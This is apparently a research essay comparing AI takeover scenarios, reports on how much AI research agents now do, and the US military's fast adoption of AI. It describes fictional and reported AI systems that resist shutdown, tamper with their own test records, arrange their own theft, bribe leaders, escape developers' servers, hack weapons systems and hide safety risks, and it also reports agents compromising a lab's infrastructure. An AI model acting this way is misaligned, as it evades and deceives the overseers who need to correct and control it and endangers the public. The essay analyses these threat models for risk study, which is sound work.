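The share of the work Claude does is also different from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before is compatible with that, partly because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead. But METR had no controlled experiment to base its estimate on, as The Rundown AI points out, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative.

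OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents complete the tasks researchers give them with nobody stepping in. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which is the running of finished models, as Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

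Some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If just over a quarter of the tasks they receive are easy, they succeed 23% of the time. If nearly three quarters are easy, they succeed 46% of the time, even though the agents haven't improved. OpenAI's mix of tasks did change over the period, and its figures can't separate the effect of better delegation from improvement in the agents.

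OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, explains how the company judges success. An AI classifier decides whether the agent did what the researcher wanted, and the company leaves out cases with an uncertain outcome. If failures are more often unclear than successes, leaving out unclear cases makes the agents look better than they are. Agents also needed a good deal of help on longer jobs. Between roughly February and July, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

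Even so, OpenAI's researchers have quickly come to rely on agents. Until June 2026, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and in October the average was 5.7 per researcher. More than two thirds of researchers typically had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of the day. This is a lot like OpenBrain in January 2027, where every researcher manages a team of AIs.

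There are also signs that researchers rely heavily on agents. Several teams at OpenAI held regular sessions to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 because agents had become good at providing this help, and one team stopped its sessions. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

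But people at OpenAI still choose the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to pause or deploy a model. Very little of what the agents wrote between January and August was high-level planning. In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and said that humans had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent model. For a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

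Anthropic's 26% is a share of all its research work, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks, so the two can't be compared directly. Outsiders have little other evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of it depends on what companies choose to release.

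These figures are evidence of adoption, not misalignment, because an aligned model could lead 26% of a company's research, and so could a misaligned model that was waiting to act.

OpenAI has had one serious case of agents acting against its wishes. In July 2026 it discovered that they had compromised its research infrastructure. This was far less than a lasting plan to gain power, but it tested whether a company that relies on its agents can still stop them. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

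In August the company restricted its Astra model again, after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week the computing power used for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team similarly asked the company to shelve Agent-4 and return to a weaker model, but OpenBrain would have lost much more by doing so. Its AIs were speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 25 in August 2027 and 50 once Agent-4 arrived, so going back to Agent-3 would have roughly halved its pace.

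## How much adoption other scenarios from 2024 to 2026 assume

The takeover in AI 2027 needs AI to do one company's research and, for the takeover to be peaceful, to advise a few officials. Other scenarios from 2024 to 2026 assume anything from almost no willing adoption to AI replacing people across the whole economy.

### A closer race in America

In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Steven Veld modifies the AI 2027 scenario. He gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind it, and has Agent-4 resist when the authorities try to shut it down. He also makes alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and the AIs more persuasive, so any difference in outcome from AI 2027's could have several causes.

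The three companies rush to market in May 2027 because they need money. Some executives want more time to fix their models and would rather spend computing power on research than on customers. Others reply that without revenue and investment the companies can't keep building data centres, and they win the argument. The new agents can do much of the world's software engineering and other remote work, and businesses automate entire operations.

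A hospital network has NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, update software in its medication-dispensing system. Neuro-2 removes a rarely triggered safety check to make the software faster. Weeks later, during a busy period, the system dispenses extra doses and four intensive care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find from the logs that Neuro-2 had identified a possible overdose and hadn't told the engineers. Neuro-2 wasn't working against anyone, but its training had rewarded speed and had never included the conditions that caused the deaths.

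The deaths set off protests in several states, where people are already angry about losing their jobs. NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%. Congress goes further than it does in AI 2027, requiring the companies to give their most advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing and approving $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

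Agent-4 appears in September, as in AI 2027. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it in case OpenBrain catches it. DeepCent's own misaligned model already runs most of that company's research, and the two AIs secretly cooperate. In October the safety team's memo leaks. The President has Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, test each other for misalignment. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its records, but officials conclude it is more likely than not misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. DeepCent also freezes its copy, but by then Agent-4 has spread to computers in other countries.

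### The governments that take Agent-4 in

Agent-4 now has very little computing power. It makes itself freely available online and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down because it refused to serve American dominance, that they can switch it off whenever they like, and that countries without it will fall behind. It also offers personal and political advantage to leaders who seem open to temptation.

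The US government threatens sanctions against any country that takes in Agent-4. It also sets aside 15% of America's AI computing power for countries that let inspectors search their data centres. Its closest allies accept, but over a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, India and Brazil, refuse and start by giving Agent-4 low-stakes tasks.

This caution doesn't last. Agent-4 secretly helps criminal groups, which makes some governments more willing to use it in policing and cyber defence. As war begins to look likely, many governments let it direct drones and missiles, and it breaks into the military software of those that refuse. The first attack comes only about a month after its first letters. Even then, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over at 10%, and much of that depends on turning people against each other.

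In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The United States retaliates but doesn't escalate, and the two misaligned AIs decide to bargain with Elara-3. The Chinese model gets half of the resources in space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the last quarter for the United States and its allies. A new AI will enforce the division under cover of an arms control treaty, and only the most senior US officials know about this part of the deal. Humans can't undo the deal, but they keep the Earth and have an aligned AI on their side, so this is at most a partial takeover.

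The removal test shows that this scenario also requires developers to use AI internally. OpenBrain's research produces Agent-4, Agent-4's security work lets it arrange the theft, and DeepCent's dependence on its own model gives Agent-4 an ally. Even in this race to market, only 13% of the world's AI computing power serves outside users by the end of 2027.

The host governments are accelerating. Without them, Agent-4 would still have an ally with a hold on much of China's military technology, but its chance of takeover would be below 10% and it would have less to bargain with. Whether a government agrees to give it weapons matters less, because Agent-4 can get some of the same control by hacking into military systems. It can do this to any army with networked software and weak defences, even one that hasn't adopted any AI.

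Delay would hurt Agent-4 much more than Agent-5 in AI 2027. Agent-5 can wait for years because no better-behaved AI is about to overtake it, while Agent-4 has only weeks because the United States has far more computing power and Elara-3 will soon be more capable. If the host governments had taken a year to connect Agent-4 to anything important, it would have had very little to bargain with. Slow adoption protects people in this story because a trustworthy AI is catching up. Veld says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project, and if Elara-3 were also misaligned, a delay might only change which AI came out ahead.

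### Whether public release lowers the risk

Veld thinks a closer race raises the risk of catastrophe by leading companies to spend less on safety. But it also brings powerful models to market sooner, which he thinks probably lowers the risks of AIs escaping human control and of a few people gaining too much power. When people outside the companies can see what AI does, they watch the companies more closely and put more money into safety.

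If the companies in his story had not released their models in May 2027, the four patients would have lived. But Congress wouldn't have passed its law that summer, and the public would have been less ready to believe the leaked memo. The President might well have let Agent-4 continue. In this story, releasing the models to the public makes takeover less likely, and the removal test has no grade for that outcome.

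But the public only learns from an AI's misbehavior if people can see it. Neuro-2 is careless and leaves a clear record. In AI 2027, Agent-5 behaves perfectly after its public release and wins over some of its critics. Neuro-2's failure helps in Veld's story because it makes officials suspicious of AI in general, including a better model from another company. Four deaths may not be enough for that. One reader commented that they would be in the news for only a day, and that it would take about 10,000 deaths to change policy as much as Veld imagines.

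The warning also depends on fast adoption. A hospital network lets a new model rewrite safety-critical software soon after its release, in a field where people expect caution. If hospitals took ten years to make such a decision, nobody would die this way in 2027 and there would be no warning, but the companies would still be using their best models for research.

Kokotajlo likes the scenario but finds the plot "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", because it packs a lot of geopolitical upheaval into a few months and then ends in a grand treaty. He writes that the United States might have kept racing and won, or there might have been a world war. He takes the story seriously partly because similar things happen quite often in his team's tabletop exercises, though treaties are easier to reach in a game. Veld thinks the bargain could plausibly have collapsed, and he wrote the version where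 it holds largely because that version was easier to model.

Kokotajlo also admits a flaw in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, where Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when humans decide to shut it down. He now thinks Agent-4 would probably resist somehow. That ending was the best evidence that taking research away from a misaligned AI prevents a takeover. If Kokotajlo is right, this works only before the AI is also guarding the company's computers.

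### A state-led race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In his account, the government hurries more than the companies do. The fourth part, *The Project*, predicts that the US government will take charge of developing AGI by 2027 or 2028. In this scenario, the leading companies merge more or less voluntarily, Congress approves trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

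Aschenbrenner expects the government to respond late and clumsily, then move very fast. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and the full effort to build an atomic bomb began only in December 1941. In early 2020, American officials were still playing down Covid a few weeks before the country shut down and Congress approved spending worth more than a tenth of GDP. If he is right, a government's slowness in 2026 is weak evidence that it will still be slow in 2028.

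In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects AI to be in many critical systems, including military ones, within a few years, because a country that held back would face "complete dominance by adversaries". In the chapter *the free world must prevail*, he suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology over Iraq in 1991. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner thinks promises to keep a human in the loop will be broken, as were earlier assurances that nobody would connect AI to the internet.

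Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is an argument about national security and doesn't predict an AI takeover. He thinks alignment is solvable and that misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest danger. But in the chapter *IIIc. Superalignment*, he describes possible failures, ranging from an agent that commits fraud to something like a robot rebellion by systems that already run the military.

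Without the military handover, those systems would lose their most convenient weapons, but they might still be able to take over. Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligences could give a country a decisive advantage through hacking, small drone forces and new weapons, even before anyone deploys them broadly. A misaligned AI with the same abilities would have some of that advantage, but less than a country, which already has the workers and factories to build the drones.

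Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI arriving so soon rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. The disagreement is mainly about dates. If AGI arrived later, armies would have more time to prepare but would still fear falling behind.

### A takeover with very little willing help

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story in which the AI needs far less cooperation. It doesn't need a minister to ask for its advice or a general to give it weapons. A fictional company, Galvanic, trains an AI called Sable and has it work on hard mathematical problems. Sable develops its own aims and hides them. A copy is soon running on computers that Galvanic doesn't control. The copy obtains money and gets people to work for it, many of them without knowing that it is an AI.

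People do come to depend on AI later in the story, after Sable causes a pandemic. They need it to find treatments and replace workers who have died or fallen ill, so they give it more computing power and robots. Adoption is fast because of the emergency Sable created.

By the removal test, Sable's takeover depends on very little adoption beyond Galvanic's own decision to build and run it. Keeping AI out of government and the army would hardly matter. The pandemic does suggest, though, that even Sable, like Agent-5, needs people until robots can replace them.

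Sable makes up for the lack of adoption with greater ability. It has to escape unnoticed, stay hidden, and direct difficult laboratory work through other people. Agent-5 avoids most of these risks because officials give it what it wants. In general, the less power people hand to an AI, the more capable it has to be to take power from them. Whether the Sable story could happen therefore depends little on how slowly ministries adopt AI, and more on computer security and the difficulty of laboratory work. Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer the story as a forecast, because they think the outcome is much easier to predict than the route to it.

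### Losing control through adoption itself

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which people lose control because organisations keep replacing them with AI that does their work better or more cheaply. The process doesn't require any AI to escape or plot.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by giving two reasons why economies and governments serve people reasonably well today. The first is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems can't run without people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. For example, a government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content.

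The US economy relies on people both as workers, who receive about 60% of GDP, and as consumers, whose spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI takes over the work, wages fall and most people have less to spend, so businesses have less reason to make what those people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to its voters. These losses of economic and political influence reinforce each other, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money lobbying against laws that would protect them.

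Several pressures push organisations to adopt AI even if nobody wants the end result. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. A company can copy an AI in moments but needs years to train a person. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes also apply to employees but mostly not to AI systems.

The last pressure can begin before AI is good at the job. If students stop training as translators because they expect AI to do the work, there will be fewer translators in ten years even if the AI never does it well. An organisation that is slow to adopt AI could then lose the option of employing people while it is still deciding whether to switch.

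This process can't happen without broad adoption, but it depends little on any single handover. If one ministry or industry kept its human staff, pressure from all the others would remain. Of all the scenarios compared here, slow diffusion most clearly holds back this one. But institutions that take forty years instead of ten will only reach the same point thirty years later, unless people use the extra time to change the incentives. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so. It also wouldn't be enough for every AI to do what its designers intended, since aligned systems can replace people too.

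The argument is stronger on why people's influence would shrink than on why they could never get it back. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder version in which people stay rich through investments or government payments while their share of economic power declines. Voters in that position might still be able to tax or restrict AI if they acted before their governments stopped needing them.

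*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of this kind share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. AI companies pay for much of their research with money from customers, or from investors who expect customers. If most organisations were very slow to adopt AI, that money might run short and progress might slow.

### Scenarios in which adoption takes years

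*The future of AI*, which the European think tank Centre for Future Generations finished in April 2025, explicitly assumes slow adoption in one of its five scenarios. In "Plateau", companies need years to fit AI into complicated business processes because they have to customise it, review its security and train their staff. No AI takes over in either of the scenario's two endings.

But AI also stops improving much in "Plateau" by the end of 2026, so no system could take over, however quickly people adopted it. In the real 2026, progress sped up. Slow adoption by businesses also doesn't prevent harm in "Plateau". In one ending, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a freely available model, and criminals use the altered versions to attack shops, delivery networks and town governments. The criminals aren't delayed by staff retraining and security reviews, as businesses are.

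None of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios separates adoption from ability. For example, none has AI become superhuman while most institutions ignore it for a decade. This follows from how the researchers built the scenarios. They listed 25 factors, kept nine, and treated each of the nine as something that either happens or doesn't, which gives 512 possible combinations. Rapid uptake of AI was on the longer list, but they left it out of the nine because it seemed to depend mostly on other factors, such as how capable the systems were. They also defined rapid uptake as more than a billion people using AI every week, which is a poor measure of how deeply AI is adopted.

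"Diplomacy" comes closest to requiring wide adoption, because the AI's escape depends on public release. An AI called Nova plants hidden weaknesses in its developer's systems while helping with security. It does nothing with them until the company offers Nova to millions of users and has to run it on less secure outside servers. A copy then escapes and makes about $140,000, mainly from scams, before the company and the authorities shut it down.

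The scare eventually leads the United States and China to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, but both countries allow private development to continue. In one of the two endings, AI then improves quickly, while outside safety researchers can study only older models. By the middle of 2031, the leading company can run tens of thousands of AI scientists at about fifty times human speed, and the public can't use any of them. Both governments then announce limited pilot projects, which they present as a way to build confidence, though generals on each side hope to gain an advantage. Low external deployment has kept these AIs away from terrorists but hasn't made anyone more certain of their goals, and the story ends without revealing whether they are misaligned.

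"Take-off" assumes the most adoption of these scenarios. By late 2028 the American President is worried about the power building up inside the leading company. He asks the company to release its best model, and offers to remove legal obstacles to adoption and award the company government contracts. The chief executive resists until the model persuades him. By 2030 people still hold the senior jobs in many organisations, but they mostly approve what AI recommends.

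In one ending of "Take-off", the AIs take over in early 2032, after waiting until they control critical economic, military and digital infrastructure. The scenario is slower than AI 2027. Its first large robot factories open at the end of 2029 and make tens of thousands of humanoid robots a month, while AI 2027 has a million a month a year earlier. The takeover still happens because the AIs are willing to wait. If adoption were even slower, they would presumably wait longer, unless people found them out first.

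### How independent the authors are

In most of these stories, the trouble starts with an AI that a company is using internally. This agreement is weak evidence because many of the authors know one another's work. Lifland and Kokotajlo helped Veld choose his events. They also advised the Centre for Future Generations, whose researchers had modelled their work partly on an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo and used AI 2027's forecasts of computing power. Daan Juijn, one of the researchers, gave Veld feedback. The think tank also belonged to an informal group whose members met regularly to criticise each other's scenarios.

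Some scenarios clearly reuse plot devices from others. In the "Take-off" takeover, rival AIs design a joint successor to pursue a compromise between their goals, much as they do in AI 2027. Veld took the same idea from AI 2027 after trying two other endings that didn't work. He writes that he doesn't know whether this reflects something real or only a lack of imagination.

The scenarios also come from a self-selected group of writers. Someone who expects ministries to need thirty years to adopt AI has little reason to write a takeover scenario, so few such people appear in the collection. The collection therefore can't show how likely any of these events are, or how often very capable AI would coexist with slow institutions. The disagreements are more informative, because writers who share many assumptions about AI still differ widely over how much help it would need from the rest of society.

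| Scenario | Roles handed over | Who hurries, and why | If adoption is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veld | Company research and security; hospital software; policing and weapons in the host countries | Companies, to raise money; host governments, for fear of American dominance | Agent-4 has less to bargain with, but the public also gets less warning |
| Situational Awareness | AI research; military and other critical systems | The US government, to stay ahead of China | A misaligned AI has fewer weapons at hand, but hacking may still be enough |
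| Yudkowsky and Soares | Very few at first; medicine and labour after the pandemic | Galvanic, to build a better AI; later everyone, because of the pandemic | Little changes early on |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Most work and decisions in the economy, culture and the state | Firms and governments, to avoid losing to competitors | People lose control later, or not at all if they change the incentives |
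| Centre for Future Generations, "Plateau" | Narrow tasks in business and daily life | Almost nobody, once progress stalls | Adoption is already slow, and no AI is capable of a takeover |
| Centre for Future Generations, "Diplomacy", second ending | Research inside companies; later, scientific projects that the governments approve | Both governments, to gain a scientific and military edge | AI still improves in private, and outsiders can't study it |
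| Centre for Future Generations, "Take-off", second ending | Research, management, infrastructure and military systems | Companies, to keep up with rivals; the President, to loosen one company's hold on AI | The AIs wait longer before they act |

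## Whether a race would make governments and armies hurry

In most of these scenarios, cautious people give an AI power because they are afraid of a rival. That explanation depends on five premises:

1. A rival is close behind.
2. Leaders think that even a small lead in AI would be decisive.
3. The AI looks trustworthy enough to use.
4. Leaders can override procurement rules, the law and public opinion.
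5. Once an AI has a role, it is hard to take the role away.

The first four explain why an army might adopt AI in a hurry. Without the fifth, hurrying would be much less dangerous, because the army could reverse its decision.

### How close China is

The historian Niall Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) put the United States at least six months ahead of China in June 2026, based on how well their AI models could hack. Anthropic's Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls, and no Chinese model could match it. Anthropic expected others to catch up within 6 to 18 months.

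Later estimates are similar or smaller. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between downloadable and closed models at six to seven months in cybersecurity. Neither figure covers models that companies keep to themselves, and the race in AI 2027 is between such models. The real gap could be wider or narrower than public tests suggest.

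Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. China can't make the most advanced chips at scale because it can't buy the machines that print them. In May 2026 Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies, said that tighter export controls would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. With a tenth of the chips, China could match the best American model and still run far fewer automated researchers.

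Governments act on what they believe about a rival, so a mistaken belief that the rival is ahead would create as much pressure to race as a true one. In the late 1950s, many American politicians thought the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, when it had fewer.

A lead can also give a country time to be cautious. A country that is six months ahead could test its AI for four months and still be first. This is one reason to want a longer lead, and Anthropic has urged American policymakers to secure one of 12 to 24 months. But the leader still has to choose to use that time cautiously. In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain refuses to pause despite a three-month lead.

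A longer American lead would also frighten China more. Ferguson thinks Xi Jinping could reasonably suspect that the United States will strike before China has finished arming, and might therefore move first against Taiwan, which makes nearly all the most advanced chips. China could do this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the United States to resist.

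### Whether leaders think a small lead is decisive

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang explain in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) how a lead of a few months could become so important. In their example, a company builds an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if much of that effort were wasted, a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. A country three months ahead would then have a lead worth two and a half years at the old pace. It might use that lead to build cyberweapons that destroy a rival's infrastructure, or sensors that reveal where the rival's nuclear submarines are.

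Hendrycks and colleagues expect that some officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton thought the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere was three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as large.

Some American leaders talk as if second place would be a disaster. "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told a journalist. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order that would have set up voluntary reviews of advanced models by federal agencies before release. He said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a weaker version in June.

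History gives reasons to doubt that a small lead decides much. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and Ferguson calls its restraint in those years striking. In the 2026 US war with Iran, AI helped American forces hit a great many targets quickly, which also ran down their stocks of some weapons. They still had no good way to respond when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, mostly with threats and a few drones and mines. But neither case involves an AI that can invent new weapons, so a president who expects one may not find these precedents reassuring.

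Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a lead in research is less decisive because a country must also be able to build and use what it invents. Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany used tanks more systematically in the Second. Similarly, a superintelligence might design a perfect missile defence for a country that lacked the factories to build it. But the importance of putting AI to use gives armies even more reason to hurry. If the country that integrates AI best will win, a general who waits for more testing gives up the advantage that matters.

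### What counts as trustworthy enough

In a January 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He didn't define alignment, and because the memo is largely about bureaucracy, he may have meant more than the goals of AI systems. But if his staff follow this rule, they could give a role to an AI that doesn't look safe, as long as it looks less risky than delay.

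The Pentagon had also disclosed no error rates or other measures of quality for GenAI.mil, its department-wide AI portal, when the platform reached 1.5 million users, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. One official requires staff to run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly to make them learn, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

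Most of that work is paperwork, where a colleague can catch a mistake. Officers might be much more careful about using AI in weapons, since a failure could kill people on their own side. The Pentagon has decided that one company's AI was too risky for its own use, although its reasons had little to do with whether the AI had hidden goals.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Anthropic signed a contract in July 2025 that made its model Claude the first frontier AI approved for classified government networks. The contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon later asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 the President ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth also moved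 to label the company a supply chain risk, which would bar its products from defence work.

A judge who later sided with the Pentagon wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse national security tasks. The Pentagon was worried that an AI would disobey openly, on its maker's instructions. A check for that kind of disobedience would not have caught Agent-5 in AI 2027, because it does what the generals ask for as long as it needs them.

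Visible misbehaviour might make armies more reluctant to deploy AI, but there is little evidence so far. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 31 August the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT to GenAI.mil. That version handles unclassified documents, so it was a much smaller risk than putting OpenAI's agents in charge of anything important.

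### Access, pilot projects and reliance

The Pentagon has given its workforce access to AI very quickly. In the summer of 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as DefenseScoop reported, and in December it opened GenAI.mil with a version of Google's Gemini. Hegseth told everyone in the department to start using it immediately and to make AI part of every working day, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The platform passed a million users in two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By September 2026 it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, Fortune (2026) reported.

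Many of the people on GenAI.mil hardly use it. In June the Department of War (2026) said that over 1.6 million people had used the platform and had written "tens of millions of prompts" in six months. Even 90 million prompts would average only about 56 per person, or roughly two a week. One official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes with it produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official couldn't use GenAI.mil inside their inbox or build agents on it, although the department counts hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform.

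Pilot projects go further, but on a small scale. In October 2026 the Pentagon began testing AI to manage its classification of secret information, according to Lawrence's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). Hegseth's strategy also set up seven flagship projects, including Agent Network, which is meant to develop AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. By May only one of the seven, GenAI.mil, had rolled out, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

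The clearest case of reliance is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs. It combines satellite and other data, picks out possible targets, and helps officers plan strikes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that all of America's combatant commands use it and that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes with targets already marked. American forces used Maven, which included Claude, in the war with Iran, where the Pentagon said they struck more than 2,000 targets in four days. Ferguson thinks such reports almost certainly exaggerate AI's role.

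People still approve Maven's targets, but at that speed they may not give each one much thought. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a person in the loop could end up just clicking "accept, accept, accept". They think human approval matters more for attacks that could escalate a war than for every small engagement.

Maven also took a long time to reach this position. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, long before ChatGPT existed, so its rise is partly evidence that AI spreads slowly.

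### What is quick and what is slow

Military hardware takes even longer. The most expensive weapon programmes now need over 12 years on average to deliver anything, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, the American government's audit office. The Pentagon has a faster route that should take five years. But hurrying has itself caused delays, because 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, which slows them down later.

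Software also faces delays. Stanley told Defense One that new contracting methods had cut the time to choose a supplier from months to days. The whole process, from inviting proposals to getting permission to run a system on military networks, could still take 18 months. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) came out on 9 February, nearly seven months before staff could use ChatGPT on the platform. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, though updating a model should be quicker than installing the first version.

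| Step | Time it took or takes |
|---|---|
| Choosing a supplier by the newer methods | Under ten days |
| GenAI.mil's first million users | Two months |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, from announcement to launch | Nearly seven months |
| Removing Claude | About seven months |
| New software, from invitation to permission to operate | Up to 18 months |
| A major weapon programme | Over 12 years on average |

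The delays get longer as AI has to connect to more secret data and more equipment. An AI that advises a minister needs little of either, though it does need clearance and somebody who trusts it. An AI that directs missiles needs links to sensors, launchers and command networks, and each link needs approval. In AI 2027, a peaceful takeover depends on AI advising a few officials, which is among the easiest roles to hand over quickly. Military control is among the slowest to hand over, but it only speeds up the takeover.

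The Pentagon's own oversight has lagged too. In 2024 its inspector general found that the AI office was late with its plan for carrying out the department's adoption strategy (DoD Office of Inspector General, *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* services and governance). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, an audit of 13 AI purchases at four agencies, recommended that each agency start systematically collecting lessons from its purchases. An organisation that doesn't do this can repeat mistakes whether or not it is in a hurry.

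### Which rules leaders can override

Hegseth's strategy creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. He also tells officials to approach questions of risk "as if we were at war". An office that refuses to share data with the Pentagon's AI staff must justify the refusal within seven days. Project funding will be based partly on usage figures, so managers have a reason to make their staff depend on AI whether or not it helps.

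The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is a policy, not a statute, so an administration that wanted to move faster could change most of it without asking Congress. As revised in January 2023, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but some kinds need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, though legal review is still required.

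Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts within 180 days. A supplier that accepts these terms can no longer forbid particular lawful uses, which removes a check outside the government's control. That check was also fragile. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business because it refused such terms, and its competitors took over the work.

Courts have resisted some of this. In August 2026 a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation made under a different law (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The Pentagon kept removing Claude throughout. The rulings came six and seven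 months after the dispute broke out, whereas in AI 2027 less than three months pass between the leak about Agent-4 and the point of no return.

In their drafts of the 2026 defence bill, the House and Senate told the Pentagon both to integrate commercial AI and to build ways of governing it, according to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. The public is more hostile to AI. Ferguson cites a poll in which 76% of Americans wanted it regulated, and reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025. But protesters have much less influence over the military's choice of software than over local construction, and often can't find out what it uses.

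Evidence on the Chinese armed forces is thinner, because they publish no audits like these. China's leaders face fewer obstacles from courts and elections, so they could probably override rules more easily. But Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found Chinese defence experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust AI. Ferguson describes a government that feels insecure because it is behind, and cites an article in which China's security chief calls for more work on preventing risks from frontier technologies. Fear of a rival could make Chinese generals adopt AI faster, but it could also make their government want an agreement.

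### Taking an AI out again

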